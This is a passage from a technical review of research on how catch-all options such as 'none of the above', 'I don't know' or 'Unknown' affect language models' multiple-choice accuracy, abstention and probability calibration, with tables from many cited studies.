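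Two small models, Kev-4B and GLiNER2.5-Decide, scored higher on the altered questions than on the originals. This may not reflect skill, because the catch-all option was correct on every altered question and a model that always chose it would have scored 100%.

Models still differ greatly. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes a test in which the right answer was missing and the instructions allowed the reply "none". The eleven models tested gave false answers to between 12% and 97.5% of the questions.

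### Training a model to choose it

Tam and colleagues also tried to fix the problem with extra training. They generated worked answers to MMLU questions in all three forms and trained three versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model. One version learned to imitate correct answers (supervised fine-tuning), and another learned from pairs of correct and incorrect answers (direct preference optimization). The third, the baseline, was trained only on ordinary questions.

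| Accuracy on MMLU | Baseline | Imitation of correct answers | Pairs of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 63.2% | 62.5% | 63.6% |
| Catch-all is right | 28.5% | 49.5% | 57.7% |
| Catch-all is wrong | 64.1% | 55.0% | 54.7% |

Training on pairs doubled accuracy when the catch-all was right but lowered it by 9 points when the catch-all was wrong. The baseline model's tendency to avoid the catch-all had helped it in those cases, because it usually left only three answers to choose from, and a guess among three is right a third of the time instead of a quarter.

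The value of the training depends on how often the catch-all is right. In a test that replaces one of four answers at random, the catch-all is right on a quarter of the questions. The baseline's accuracy would then be 0.25 × 28.5 + 0.75 × 64.1, or 55.2%, practically equal to the 55.5% for the model trained on pairs. If the catch-all were right less than about 24% of the time, the training would lower accuracy.

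On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions not used in training, the same method raised accuracy from 18.2% to 38.9% when the catch-all was right and lowered it from 39.0% to 30.0% when it was wrong. If the catch-all were right on a quarter of the questions, overall accuracy would fall from 33.8% to 32.2%. The trained model certainly chose the catch-all more often, but these results give little reason to think that it had become much better at identifying when the catch-all was right.

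### "None of the above" or "something else"?

The wording of the catch-all affects how often models choose it. Tam and colleagues tried four phrases on three models, in questions where the catch-all was right:

| Accuracy | Llama 8B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer not found" | 13.4% | 22.4% | 37.6% |
| "No valid options" | 21.6% | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| "None of the options given is correct" | 25.6% | 35.8% | 49.4% |
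| "None of the above" | 32.3% | 31.7% | 47.6% |

"Answer not found" did worst for all three models. It could describe an unsuccessful search as easily as a list of false answers, so a model may not treat it as a claim about the list. The last two phrases did about equally well on average, and no phrase brought any model to 50%.

*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) compared "none of the above" with "something else" as the catch-all option on 300 school-level mathematics problems. When there were five options and the catch-all was always right, GPT-3.5 chose "none of the above" 32.3% of the time and "something else" 16.7% of the time. The "none of the above" wording did not make the model choose the catch-all indiscriminately, since accuracy when the catch-all was always wrong was 85.3% with "none of the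 above" and 83.7% with "something else".

With eleven options, the difference almost disappeared, at 11.3% against 12.0%. This comparison covers only the choices of one old model, not its probabilities, so it does not show which phrase would suit a current model. It does suggest that anyone adding a catch-all option should test its exact wording.

### Close alternatives and unrelated ones

The other options probably matter more than the wording. Song and colleagues also checked the models' written reasoning by hand. When "something else" was the right answer, GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80% of the mathematics problems but chose "something else" on only 17%. The models often picked the listed number closest to their own result, and some of the wrong options were only 5% away from the correct number.

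GPT-4o did not have this difficulty. It chose "something else" on 97.7% of the problems, although it solved only 92.0% of them without a list of options. A model can choose "something else" correctly even when it miscalculates, because its wrong answer is usually not on the list either. Choosing "something else" correctly is therefore weaker evidence of knowledge than choosing a specific answer correctly. On simple logic puzzles, GPT-4o chose "something else" correctly 84% of the time, but its reasoning was sound on only 42% of the puzzles.

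Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, gave three decision models lists of options without a right answer and recorded how often they chose "none of the above". To vary how closely the options were related to the question, he filled some lists with options drawn at random from other questions and others with the question's original wrong options.

| Share of answers that were "none of the above" | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
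|---|---|---|---|
| Random software tools for a user's request | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Random passages for a trivia question | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Passages originally listed with the question | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Articles of law in human-rights cases | 37% | 7% | 17% |

With unrelated options, the catch-all works very well. It also repairs a serious fault of forced choice. When the list of random tools had no catch-all, the three models selected a useless tool with an average confidence of 0.74 to 0.79. (GPT-6 Luna returned no answer at all for 46% of the lists of random options, and its figures in the table leave these out.)

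The legal cases are 153 real cases in which the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of any of the ten listed articles, so Munot had no right answers to remove. To choose the catch-all, a model had to predict the court's decision from the facts. The court found at least one violation in 847 of the full set of 1,000 cases, so a model that could not predict the outcome often had good reason to choose an article. The low figures therefore reflect the difficulty of these cases as well as the models' tendency to avoid the catch-all. Even so, the models' average confidence of 0.83 to 0.87 without a catch-all was far too high for lists with no right answer.

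Munot did not report how often the models chose the catch-all when it was wrong, but another of his tests sets an upper limit. When a list contained one suitable tool and ended with "None", the models found the right tool 67% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the tool's position, so they wrongly chose "None" at most 20% to 33% of the time.

The video models also had more trouble with close alternatives. Wang and colleagues measured how similar each wrong answer was in meaning to the right one. The average similarity was 0.78 on questions about time, such as the order of events, and 0.66 on other questions. Qwen3-VL chose the catch-all on 9% of questions about perceiving time, compared with 17% overall. It answered 80% of these time questions correctly when the right answer was on the list, so they were not too difficult for it. The pattern held for most of the open models, but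 Gemini 2.5 Flash did better than usual on questions that required reasoning about time.

*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) used the most demanding lists. It paired each of 70 patient descriptions, mostly of rare diseases, with 5 to 18 diagnoses that AI systems had proposed. In 18 cases, none of the diagnoses was right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol never chose "none of the above" in those 18 cases, although it answered 99% of the questions from a Spanish medical examination correctly. Jev never chose it either, GPT-6 Luna chose it in 4 cases, and Microsoft's decision model chose it in 3.

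Another model, Laya, was more likely to reject a list that contained the right diagnosis than one that did not. It chose "none of the above" in 32 of the 52 cases where the right diagnosis was on the list, and in 9 of the 18 where it was missing. Although 9 of 18 looks like the best result, Laya's accuracy without the catch-all was no better than chance.

With only 18 cases, these rates are imprecise, but they agree with the results for the other close alternatives. A program that sorts business documents can probably rely on "none of these" to catch a restaurant menu among the invoices, but it is much more likely to miss a credit note, which resembles an invoice.

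## What changes when "I don't know" is offered?

When a question has no stated penalty for mistakes, a model that maximizes its score should ignore an added "I don't know" option. A more cautious model may decline some questions, but the ratios between the probabilities of the other answers should stay the same.

Models rarely decline to answer a multiple-choice question unless "I don't know" is one of the options. *Look at the Text* (2024) labeled about 1,900 replies from three open models by hand and found no case of "I do not know". When the options included that answer, the models often chose it.

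### Four-option questions and true/false questions

How often models choose "I don't know" depends heavily on the type of question. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 500 questions from each of six datasets. They asked each question once with its ordinary answers and once with "Unknown" added.

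| | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Chose "Unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-option questions | 84.5% | 83.3% | 2.3% |
| True/false questions | 79.4% | 59.5% | 34.5% |

On four-option questions, the models rarely chose "Unknown", even when they were often wrong. On LogiQA, a logic test, GPT-5.4-nano answered only half of the questions correctly but chose "Unknown" on just 5.6%.

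Ling and colleagues call the large effect on true/false questions "abstention inflation" and argue that much of it comes from the prompt rather than from real uncertainty. When they replaced "Unknown" with a random word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose that word almost as often. In one reply, a model wrote that "Cerulean" would serve as a placeholder for uncertainty. When they removed the extra option and repeated the declined questions, the models got 66% right, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

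Much of this may have a simpler explanation in the true/false questions, which come from two logic datasets, FLD and FOLIO. Each question gives some facts and a conclusion. In the full datasets, a conclusion can be true, false or undecided by the facts, and "Unknown" is the correct label for the undecided ones. "Unknown" is therefore a claim about the facts here, more like a catch-all than an abstention. Offering it also makes the problem harder. When the only options are "True" and "False", a model that finds no proof of the conclusion can infer that it is false, but that inference fails once "Unknown" is an option. When Ling and colleagues asked the models why they had abstained, the models attributed this to the question rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases, which fits this reading. On four-option medical questions, where "Unknown" is never correct, the models mostly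 didn't choose it.

The models chose "Unknown" selectively. They chose it for 85% of the conclusions that were undecided, compared with 34.5% of those that were true or false. They were right on about 91% of the true/false questions they did answer (59.5/65.5). When they had to answer the ones they otherwise declined, they were right on 66%.

Ling and colleagues estimate that the models knew the answer to at least 32% of the questions they declined. If the models knew 32% and guessed the rest, getting half of those right, they would score 66%. But a model that gave each right answer a probability of 0.66, and was sure of none, would often score about the same if it sampled its replies. An accuracy of 66% therefore shows that the models had useful information about these questions, but not how many answers they knew.

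### Second Guess

An added "I don't know" can also change a model's answer when the model doesn't choose it. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Second Guess*, use such changes to detect uncertainty. Their method takes two calls:

1. Ask a four-option question and record the answer.
2. Insert "I don't know" at a random position in the list and ask again.
3. If the two answers match, keep the answer. If they differ in any way, count the question as an abstention.

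They tested four small open models: Granite 3.3 2B, Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered 100 questions from each of four datasets, CommonsenseQA, QASC, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. Adding up their results for all 1,600 pairs of answers gives this picture:

| First answer | Same answer again | Different listed answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (956) | 807 | 138 | 11 |
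| Wrong (644) | 322 | 301 | 21 |

When "I don't know" was offered, the models changed half of their wrong answers but only 16% of their right ones, so a change is a useful warning that the original answer may be wrong. They switched to "I don't know" only 32 times and to a different substantive answer 439 times. Those 439 switches barely changed overall accuracy, since 153 wrong answers became right and 138 right answers became wrong.

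Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal compare methods by "composite risk", the share of questions on which a method either gives a wrong answer or withdraws a right one.

| Method | Wrong answers given | Composite risk |
|---|---|---|
| First answer only | 40.3% | 40.3% |
| One call, with "I don't know" listed | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| Model checks its own answer | 32.6% | 32.6% |
| Entropy cutoff | 32.0% | 36.6% |
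| Entropy cutoff, with "I don't know" listed | 29.9% | 34.7% |
| Second Guess | 20.1% | 29.4% |

The entropy cutoff withdraws an answer when the model's probabilities are unusually spread out. On the original lists, it withdrew 13% of answers, while Second Guess withdrew 29%. Of the answers that Second Guess withdrew, 68% were wrong, compared with 64% for the cutoff. That share usually falls as a method withdraws more answers, so Second Guess seems to have been better at detecting wrong answers.

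The composite risk reported for self-checking must be too low, because it equals the share of wrong answers and so leaves out the right answers lost through checking. Llama, for example, gave 80 right answers on CommonsenseQA before checking and only 58 after. Counting such losses across all the models raises the risk to at least 38%, so Second Guess beats self-checking by more than the paper reports.

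Composite risk fell most where the models performed worst. For Llama on SuperGPQA, it fell from 68% to 42%, while for Qwen on CommonsenseQA it stayed at 14%. On versions of Qwen and Llama given extra training on each dataset, Second Guess reduced average risk by 8 points, compared with about 1 point for the entropy cutoffs.

### What a switch implies

Under IIA, "I don't know" can take probability from A and B, but it cannot move B ahead of A. If a model always gives its most probable answer, none of the 439 switches should have happened. (If it samples its answers with some randomness, chance alone will produce some.)

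A model is most likely to switch answers when two of them were nearly tied. If A has a probability of 0.41 and B has 0.39, a shift of about 0.05 nats in their log-odds is enough to reverse their order. If A has 0.90 and B has 0.05, it takes about 2.9 nats. Second Guess therefore tests how easily a small disturbance can overturn an answer, and the meaning of "I don't know" may have little to do with the result. Inserting "I don't know" also changes the letters of all the options after it, which can itself affect a model's choice.

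A control could separate these explanations by adding an irrelevant fifth option, or just reordering the original four, and counting the switches. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal ran no such control. In the nearest comparison, Rajput and colleagues found that unrelated options changed Jev's top answer on 5–6% of bank customers' requests, and on 14–16% of those where the top two answers were in close competition. The small models switched to another substantive answer on 27% of questions, but they are weaker than Jev and had harder questions, so the difference can't be attributed to the words "I don't know".

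The small models' reluctance to choose "I don't know" has a parallel in *SATA-BENCH* (2025), which covers questions with several right answers. In one of its methods, a model picks answers until it chooses a stopping option. When that option was "I don't know" instead of "none of the above", three small models picked more answers, and a smaller share of their picks were right. The paper suggests that a model would rather pick a wrong answer than admit ignorance. But "I don't know" is also an odd signal for stopping, because a well-informed model that has picked every right answer would stop because none of the remaining answers is right, not because it doesn't know.

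### Does Jev hide an "I don't know"?

Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, proposes that Jev sets aside some probability for uncertainty even when none of the listed options expresses it. The evidence comes from Sys1Cal-v1, a set of questions whose exact probabilities are known. For example, if a collection contains 800 "zors" and 200 "nifs", the chance that a randomly drawn object is a zor is 0.8. The dataset has 92 problems, some requiring conditional probability or Bayes' rule, in 365 versions that present the same facts as counts, tables, prose and so on.

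Porcedda put each version to Jev ten times in three formats and averaged the results. The formats were a yes/no question, a choice between "False" and "True", and a scale of ten levels from "Completely false" to "Completely true". Porcedda converted the scale to a single probability by giving the levels values from 0 to 1 and taking the average. The overlap score is 1 minus the distance between Jev's probability and the true one.

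| Format | Mean overlap with the truth |
|---|---|
| Yes/no | 0.918 |
| True/false choice | 0.764 |
| Ten-level scale | 0.886 |

The choice format was the least accurate, and it tended to give "True" very high probabilities once the correct value reached 0.5. It was also the most sensitive to presentation. The probabilities for two versions of the same problem differed by 0.10 on average, compared with 0.04 in the yes/no format.

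Porcedda's explanation is that Jev divides its probability among true (*T*), uncertain (*U*) and false (*F*). The choice format has no place for *U*, so it drops that share and renormalizes the other two:

P(True) = *T*/(*T* + *F*) = *T*/(1 − *U*)

In Porcedda's example, *T* is 0.400, *U* is 0.367 and *F* is 0.233. Dropping *U* gives 0.400/0.633 = 0.632, which makes a statement that is probably false look probably true. Suppose a wrong decision carries a loss of 100 and passing the case to a person carries a loss of 45. A program should treat the statement as true at 0.632, with an expected loss of 36.8, but as false at 0.400, with an expected loss of 40. If the probability could be anywhere from *T* to *T* + *U*, or 0.400 to 0.767, a cautious program should pass the case on, because either decision could have an expected loss of 60 or more.

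Porcedda offered Jev only "False" and "True", with no third option, and inferred *U* from a fitted curve. This involved taking the average from the ten-level scale, μ, as *T*, assuming that *U* = μ^α(1 − μ)^β, and choosing the values of α and β (0.530 and 1.011) that best turn the scale results into the choice results. The curve fits fairly well, explaining 83% of the variation, but it was designed to close the gap between the two sets of results, so a good fit is weak evidence that *U* exists.

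The curve also subtracts the whole uncertain share from "False". For a fair coin, μ is 0.5, which makes *U* 0.34 and leaves 0.16 for *F*, so the predicted probability of "True" is 0.76. It is hard to see why uncertainty about a fair coin should count only against "False". A bias toward the word "True", or toward the last option, which is "True" in Porcedda's published example, would have the same effect.

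Another possible cause is sharpening, which pushes probabilities toward 0 and 1 by multiplying their log-odds by a number above 1. Sharpening alone leaves 0.5 unchanged and makes 0.4 smaller, so it can't turn 0.400 into 0.632. Combined with a constant bias toward "True", however, it gives almost the same curve as Porcedda's formula. Here the log-odds are multiplied by 1.5 and then increased by 1.2:

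| Average from the scale | Choice probability with a hidden *U* | With sharpening and a bias toward "True" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Both explanations use two adjustable numbers, and the results could hardly tell them apart.

Porcedda's best overlap, 0.931, is for the range from *T* to *T* + *U*, which is 0.29 wide on average. A range scores well more easily than a single number because the score is a perfect 1 if the true probability falls anywhere inside it. The lower end of the range is the average from the scale, which has an overlap of 0.886 by itself, and extending the range upward can only raise the score. The hidden share therefore adds only 0.045 of the 0.167 gain over the raw choice format. When Porcedda instead used the curve to correct the choice probabilities,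 the overlap was 0.880, which is lower than the overlap from simply asking yes/no questions.

Porcedda acknowledges that the results do not prove Jev represents a third truth value. Later tests make a permanent hidden share look less likely. In *Typed Decision Probabilities Can Fail Silently*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked two versions of Jev about tokens drawn from bags holding known numbers of tokens in four colors. In the choice format, the average error fell from 0.210 in version 1.13 to 0.037 in version 1.14, while the yes/no error stayed near 0.03. So an update can remove most of the distortion without changing the format.

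They also corrected version 1.13 for sharpening alone. With the correction, 7.8% of its choice probabilities fell on the wrong side of a decision cutoff, compared with 18.5% on a similar set of bags without it. Sharpening seems to account for a good part of the error, though the yes/no format still did better, at 3.7%. Zhou and colleagues also cite an audit by Sharma and others, which found that yes/no questions and two-option lists gave nearly the same probabilities on every model tested. That result is hard to reconcile with the large gap Porcedda found.

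On more ordinary tasks, Deußer and colleagues found that Jev's choice probabilities were well calibrated across 37 datasets. A model can be well calibrated without giving the exact probability for each question.

The next experiment is to add "can't tell" as an option. In Porcedda's example, "can't tell" should receive a probability of about 0.37, and "True" should remain 1.7 times as likely as "False". This result would still need careful interpretation, because "can't tell" can be a correct answer even when the probability that the statement is true is known to be exactly 0.4.

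### Direct measurements are scarce

Almost no published work seems to measure every option's probability on the same questions with and without "I don't know". Rajput and colleagues had a suitable design, but none of the five options they added was an abstention. *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) compared four-option and six-option lists inside a Llama model and found that the parts of the network that were good at picking answers stayed about equally accurate. Because it added "none of the above" and "I don't know" together, it can't separate their effects.

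Some of the best evidence comes from opinion surveys. *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added "Don't know" to 126 survey questions that already had a middle answer, such as "about half", and drew 50 replies to each version from nine models. In people, the new option takes some replies from the middle answer. The middle answer also lost 2 to 4 percentage points in the three base versions of Llama 2, but it gained 12 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo. If "Don't know" had taken probability from all the answers in proportion, none of them could have gained. The models are old and the questions have no right answers, so the result shows that such a distortion can happen but not how common it is today.

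Ling and colleagues measured the probability of the word "Unknown" inside three versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. Listing the word as an option raised its log probability at the last layer by 5.4 in the base model and by 11.7 in a version trained to follow instructions. If these are natural logarithms, the word became about 220 times as likely in the base model and 120,000 times as likely in the instruction-trained version. Any model should give a word more probability once it is a permitted answer, so the difference between the versions is more informative than the rise itself. Ling and colleagues did not report how listing "Unknown" affected the odds between "True" and "False".

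In *Cross-Primitive Consistency in Jev*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the option's probability with the probability from a direct question about the same thing. They gave three models named JevK5 a list with two candidate answers and "unable to answer", and separately asked them whether the question could be answered. The two probabilities differed by 0.19 to 0.26 on average, and the resulting decisions conflicted in 17% to 37% of cases, least often in the largest model.

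In about 25% of cases, the 4-billion-parameter model's response to the direct question pointed to "unanswerable" while its response to the list did not. The reverse happened in 4%. A list may discourage abstention by offering something concrete to choose. It can also be informative, because one of the two candidates was correct for every answerable question, and the presence of a correct answer could reasonably be evidence that the question has one.

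## Does an added option change the odds among the other answers?

Suppose a model gives A 0.63, B 0.27 and an added option 0.10. Dropping the added option and renormalizing gives 0.70 and 0.30. These match the probabilities the model would give without the option only if adding it reduced A and B by the same proportion. If it reduced B by a larger proportion, the original probabilities might have been 0.65 and 0.35, which rescaling cannot recover.

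Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, describes early signs that models break this condition, from work in 2022 with Google's language models and questions from the World Values Survey. Asked how important family is, a model might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%, with almost no probability on "not at all important". With that last option removed, the figures might be 75% and 15%. Under IIA, removing an option can only raise the probabilities of the others, but here the leading answer fell. The figures illustrate a pattern that Johnson saw repeatedly and are not a systematic measurement. The removed option is also not quite irrelevant, because without it "not very important" becomes the bottom of the scale and may cover more opinions.

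Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024), in *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, had five models rank the answers to MMLU questions. Removing a wrong answer often changed the order of the other three, and removing the right one changed it more. Rankings don't show how far the probabilities moved, however.

### A preregistered test of Jev

Rajput and colleagues measured the shift directly in version 1.13.0 of Jev. They registered five hypotheses and fixed the questions, the added options and the analysis code before the first measurement. The study took 299,463 calls and cost $6.79.

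Jev had to pick the label that described each of 2,500 texts: 1,000 requests from bank customers, 1,000 requests from a broader collection and 500 news stories. Rajput and colleagues first did a run with the full set of labels to find the right answer's strongest rival, the wrong label with the highest average probability. In the main test, they started with a list of only these two answers, then added a third option. They averaged the results over both orders of the right answer and its rival to cancel any effect of order.

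They calculated shifts only for the 647 texts, about a quarter of the total, on which both answers had a probability of at least 0.05. They also corrected for noise between identical calls, as described earlier. On simulated data with no true shift, the corrected measure averaged zero, while a simpler correction still showed a shift.

| Added option | Probability it received (bank requests) | Typical shift, in nats | Average shift toward the right answer |
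|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 0.1% | 0.20–0.23 | +0.05 |
| Random label from the same set | 0.1% | 0.20–0.21 | +0.03 |
| Label similar to the right answer | 1.0% | 0.26–0.31 | +0.01 |
| Label similar to the rival | 1.3% | 0.24–0.32 | +0.10 |
| Paraphrase of the rival | 10.4% | 0.43–0.52 | +0.36 |

The typical shift is the root mean square after correcting for noise, and each range covers the two sets of requests. All ten shifts were statistically significant. The noise, meaning the variation between identical runs, was 0.15 to 0.17 nats in the same comparisons, so the smaller shifts were only slightly larger than the noise. The news stories gave similar results.

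Adding an option that took 0.1% of the probability shifted the odds among the other answers by 0.20 to 0.23 nats. The abstract gives a range of 0.20 to 0.52 nats for options that took at most 0.1%, but the upper part of that range comes from the paraphrases, which took about 10%.

This is still far more than if the added option took probability from the other answers in proportion. An option that takes 0.1% in proportion lowers a probability of 0.70 to 0.699, and renormalizing restores it. A shift of 0.2 nats, which renormalizing does not undo, moves 0.70 to 0.66 or 0.74, and the 0.3 nats seen with some of the similar labels moves it to 0.63 or 0.76.

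Unrelated options moved the odds in both directions, so their average effect was small. That small effect favored the right answer only where Jev already rated it more likely, which suggests mild sharpening. A label similar to the rival drew probability mainly from the rival and so raised the right answer's odds against it. However, Rajput and colleagues found no clear average effect from a label similar to the right answer when that label came last in the list.

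Similar labels shifted the odds further toward the right answer when they came first instead of last. The average shift rose from 0.10 to 0.18 nats for the rival's neighbor and from 0.01 to 0.10 nats for the right answer's neighbor. Giving the options neutral names such as "Option 37" and moving the label text into a description did not make the shifts smaller.

### Paraphrases and identical copies

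Paraphrasing the rival tests Luce's axiom against elimination by aspects, as in the example with two Sydneys. Jev's average probabilities fell between the two predictions:

| | Right answer | Rival | Paraphrase of the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.66 | 0.34 | |
| After | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Luce's prediction | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Elimination by aspects | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

The right answer kept nearly all its probability, as it should. The rival and its paraphrase split the rest unevenly, and the paraphrase scored higher than the original wording on a quarter of the texts. Their combined probability was 0.36, close to the rival's original 0.34. Dropping the paraphrase and renormalizing would raise the right answer's probability to 0.73, so renormalizing makes the estimate worse here.

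Models can assign different probabilities to identically worded options. Munot gave three decision models lists of five copies of a correct answer, distinguished only by random IDs, so each copy should have received 0.20. The average gap between the highest and lowest copy was 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev, depending on the dataset, and 37 to 79 points for Liquid d1 and GPT-6 Luna Decisions. Those two models usually chose the first copy.

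### Longer lists

Rajput and colleagues then extended the two-answer lists, up to Jev's limit of 255 options. They added either unrelated labels or labels from the same set, switching to unrelated ones when the set ran out.

| Options in the list | Typical shift, unrelated labels | Typical shift, same set | Accuracy, unrelated labels | Accuracy, same set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 85.2% | 85.5% |
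| 16 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 85.2% | 85.6% |
| 64 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 84.0% | 85.9% |
| 255 | 1.02 | 0.80 | 81.4% | 83.9% |

The shift in log-odds kept growing as the list got longer. A shift of 1 nat changes a probability of 0.70 to either 0.46 or 0.86, depending on the direction. With 255 options, the unrelated labels together received only 6.8% of the probability, but they moved the log-odds against the right answer by an average of 0.31 nats.

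In another model, adding options to a question increased the right answer's lead over one fixed rival option. Khan, Tiwari and Kumar R (2026), in *Rigel-Ladon*, tested the open decision model Laya and a version they had trained further. Each doubling of the list increased the lead by 0.24 to 0.54 nats in the released version and by 0.80 to 2.07 nats in the version they trained further. They had predicted that the lead would shrink in the released version. The cause is unclear because they did not control how similar the added options were to the rival.

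Their figures are for raw scores, which Laya's software divides by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. The retrained version always divides by 5, so the log-odds a user sees grow by only 0.16 to 0.41 nats per doubling.

The released version has a more mechanical problem, because its temperature depends on the number of options, at 1.0 for six to ten and 0.5 for eleven or more. Adding an eleventh option therefore doubles the log-odds between any two answers, even if their raw scores stay the same. Two answers in the ratio 0.70 to 0.30 would move to 0.84 to 0.16. On lists of twelve options, this version's confidence averaged 95% and its accuracy was 74%.

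### Calibration can change even if the odds do not

*Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) uses BEAR, a test of factual knowledge in which the model never sees a list of candidate answers. A program puts each candidate into a sentence, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan", gets the model's probability for the whole sentence, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1 across the candidates. Adding a candidate can't change the probability of another sentence, so the odds among the other answers stay the same and the method satisfies IIA by construction.

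Confidence and accuracy still fell as the number of candidates rose toward 60. In ordinary next-word models with under 1 billion parameters, confidence fell faster than accuracy, which reduced their overconfidence. The pattern was weaker in larger models. For Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy fell faster than confidence at first, so calibration got worse before settling at around 15 to 20 candidates. A difference in calibration between short and long lists is therefore not evidence that the odds among the answers have changed.

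The same caution applies to *Self-Ensemble* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which gave three older models the same questions with two, four, six and eight options. Average accuracy fell from 90% with two options to 67% with eight. Confidence fell on the questions the models got right and rose on those they got wrong, which the paper calls "confidence distortion". But because the models got more questions wrong with eight options, the groups being compared contain different questions. Some of the rise may come from questions the models got wrong only after a tempting option was added.

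Khan and colleagues offer a way to predict the loss of accuracy. If the right answer faces *K* − 1 equally strong rivals and the odds are fixed, its odds of winning are proportional to 1/(*K* − 1). The log-odds of a correct answer should then fall by ln(*K* − 1) relative to a two-option list. They allowed a slope *c*:

ln(accuracy/(1 − accuracy)) = *a* − *c* ln(*K* − 1)

For Laya, *c* was between 0.68 and 0.88, which makes sense because most added options are weaker than the strongest rival. The average accuracies in *Self-Ensemble* give a *c* of about 0.76 between two and eight options. Curves fitted to Laya's results with up to six options predicted its accuracy with seven to twelve options to within 0.6 points on average. The curves were off by 5 to 11 points on longer lists that mixed 35 labels from five tasks, and all the texts were synthetic, so the formula may not hold elsewhere.

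### Scoring options separately

Two comparison models help explain Jev's behavior. Kev-4B scores each option separately and then normalizes the scores, and adding an option moved its odds by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats. Qwen3.5-4B-Base reads all the options in its prompt, and adding one moved its odds by 0.70 to 1.10 nats. Jev's odds moved by 0.20 to 0.56 nats, which is between the two. The Qwen model was already weak at choosing between answers, though, and got only 55% of the contested two-option questions right.

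When unrelated options were added to the contested texts, Kev-4B's accuracy fell from 75% with two options to 58% with 255, while Jev's fell from 73% to 63%. Fixed odds therefore did not make Kev-4B better at handling long lists. As Luce's axiom predicts, Kev-4B also had trouble with paraphrases. The right answer lost much of its probability when the list included both the rival answer and a paraphrase of it.

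Jev's sensitivity seems to come from reading a question's options together. By contrast, adding as many as 128 unrelated yes/no questions to the same call changed the right answer's average probability by less than 0.001.

Rajput and colleagues then used the yes/no-per-option format, asking Jev about each label separately. The ratio between the "yes" probabilities of the right answer and its rival moved by no more than about 0.02 nats, even with 128 options. They had hoped this would fix the problem without reducing accuracy, but choosing the label with the highest "yes" probability was 8.7 points less accurate than asking Jev to choose from the list. With 128 options, accuracy was 69%, compared with 85% for the list. Ties explain little of the loss, since counting every tie for first place as correct still gave only 78.5% overall, compared with 85.4% for the list.

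Jev evidently chooses better when it sees the alternatives side by side, but each probability then depends on the list. Li and colleagues report that TypeSafe describes list probabilities as relative to the options and yes/no probabilities as absolute. They found that the two differed by an average of 0.09 for the same label.

### Why the top answer usually stays the same

Adding one option that was not a paraphrase changed Jev's top answer on only 5–6% of all bank requests, compared with 1% when the same list was repeated. Accuracy was between 85.3% and 86.1% with the added option and 85.5% without it.

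The top answer changes only if the shift is larger than its lead, but a smaller shift can still move its probability across a program's confidence cutoff. If an answer has a probability of 0.92 on a two-option list, a shift of 0.3 nats against it lowers that to 0.89. It is still easily the top answer, but a program with a cutoff of 0.9 would now send the case to a reviewer.

On longer lists, small changes can also add up. If the right answer leads each of eleven others by 4 nats, its probability is 1/(1 + 11*e*⁻⁴), or 0.83. If every lead shrinks to 3 nats, the right answer is still the most probable, but its probability falls to 0.65.

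Khan and colleagues found this pattern in Laya. They asked it to compare the right answer with each rival in a separate two-option question, and measured how often the right answer won every comparison. On the longest lists they tested this way, with 12 or 24 options, that rate was within 4.7 points of Laya's actual accuracy. But when they combined the pairwise odds into a probability for the right answer, as IIA allows, the result differed from the probability Laya itself gave by 9 to 23 points on average.

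Averages can hide these changes. Munot removed the highest-ranked correct answer from lists that had several, then compared the next correct answer's renormalized probability with the probability the model gave it after the removal. The averages differed by 0.01 to 0.13, depending on the model and dataset, but larger shifts on individual questions could have canceled out. Munot also cites work by Li and Chen in which renormalized probabilities predicted overall accuracy after options were removed. This method may estimate a benchmark score well and still give the wrong confidence for a particular answer.

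### Does this apply to "none of the above"?

Rajput and colleagues added many kinds of label, including news topics, customer requests and the names of emotions, but never a catch-all. They also tested only one version of Jev on one kind of task, and a language model wrote the paraphrases without human review. "None of the above" would probably move Jev's odds too, since even an irrelevant news topic does, but the size and direction of the shift are unknown. A catch-all refers to every other option and could take much more probability than a news topic. Rerunning the experiment with a catch-all would cost about $7.

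In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) did add a real catch-all option, though they recorded choices instead of probabilities. Their benchmark asks models to recommend a course of action in nuclear policy scenarios that have no right answers, such as whether to escalate a crisis or join an arms-control agreement. Eight models had already answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order. The researchers then added "None of the above" to 17 of the prompts and asked each model once more, which gave 136 responses.

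The models chose the catch-all 40 times. They chose a listed option in the other 96 responses, 77% of which matched the answer that the same model had given most often before. The 23% that differed may not be due to the catch-all, because the models also change their answers when nothing has been added.

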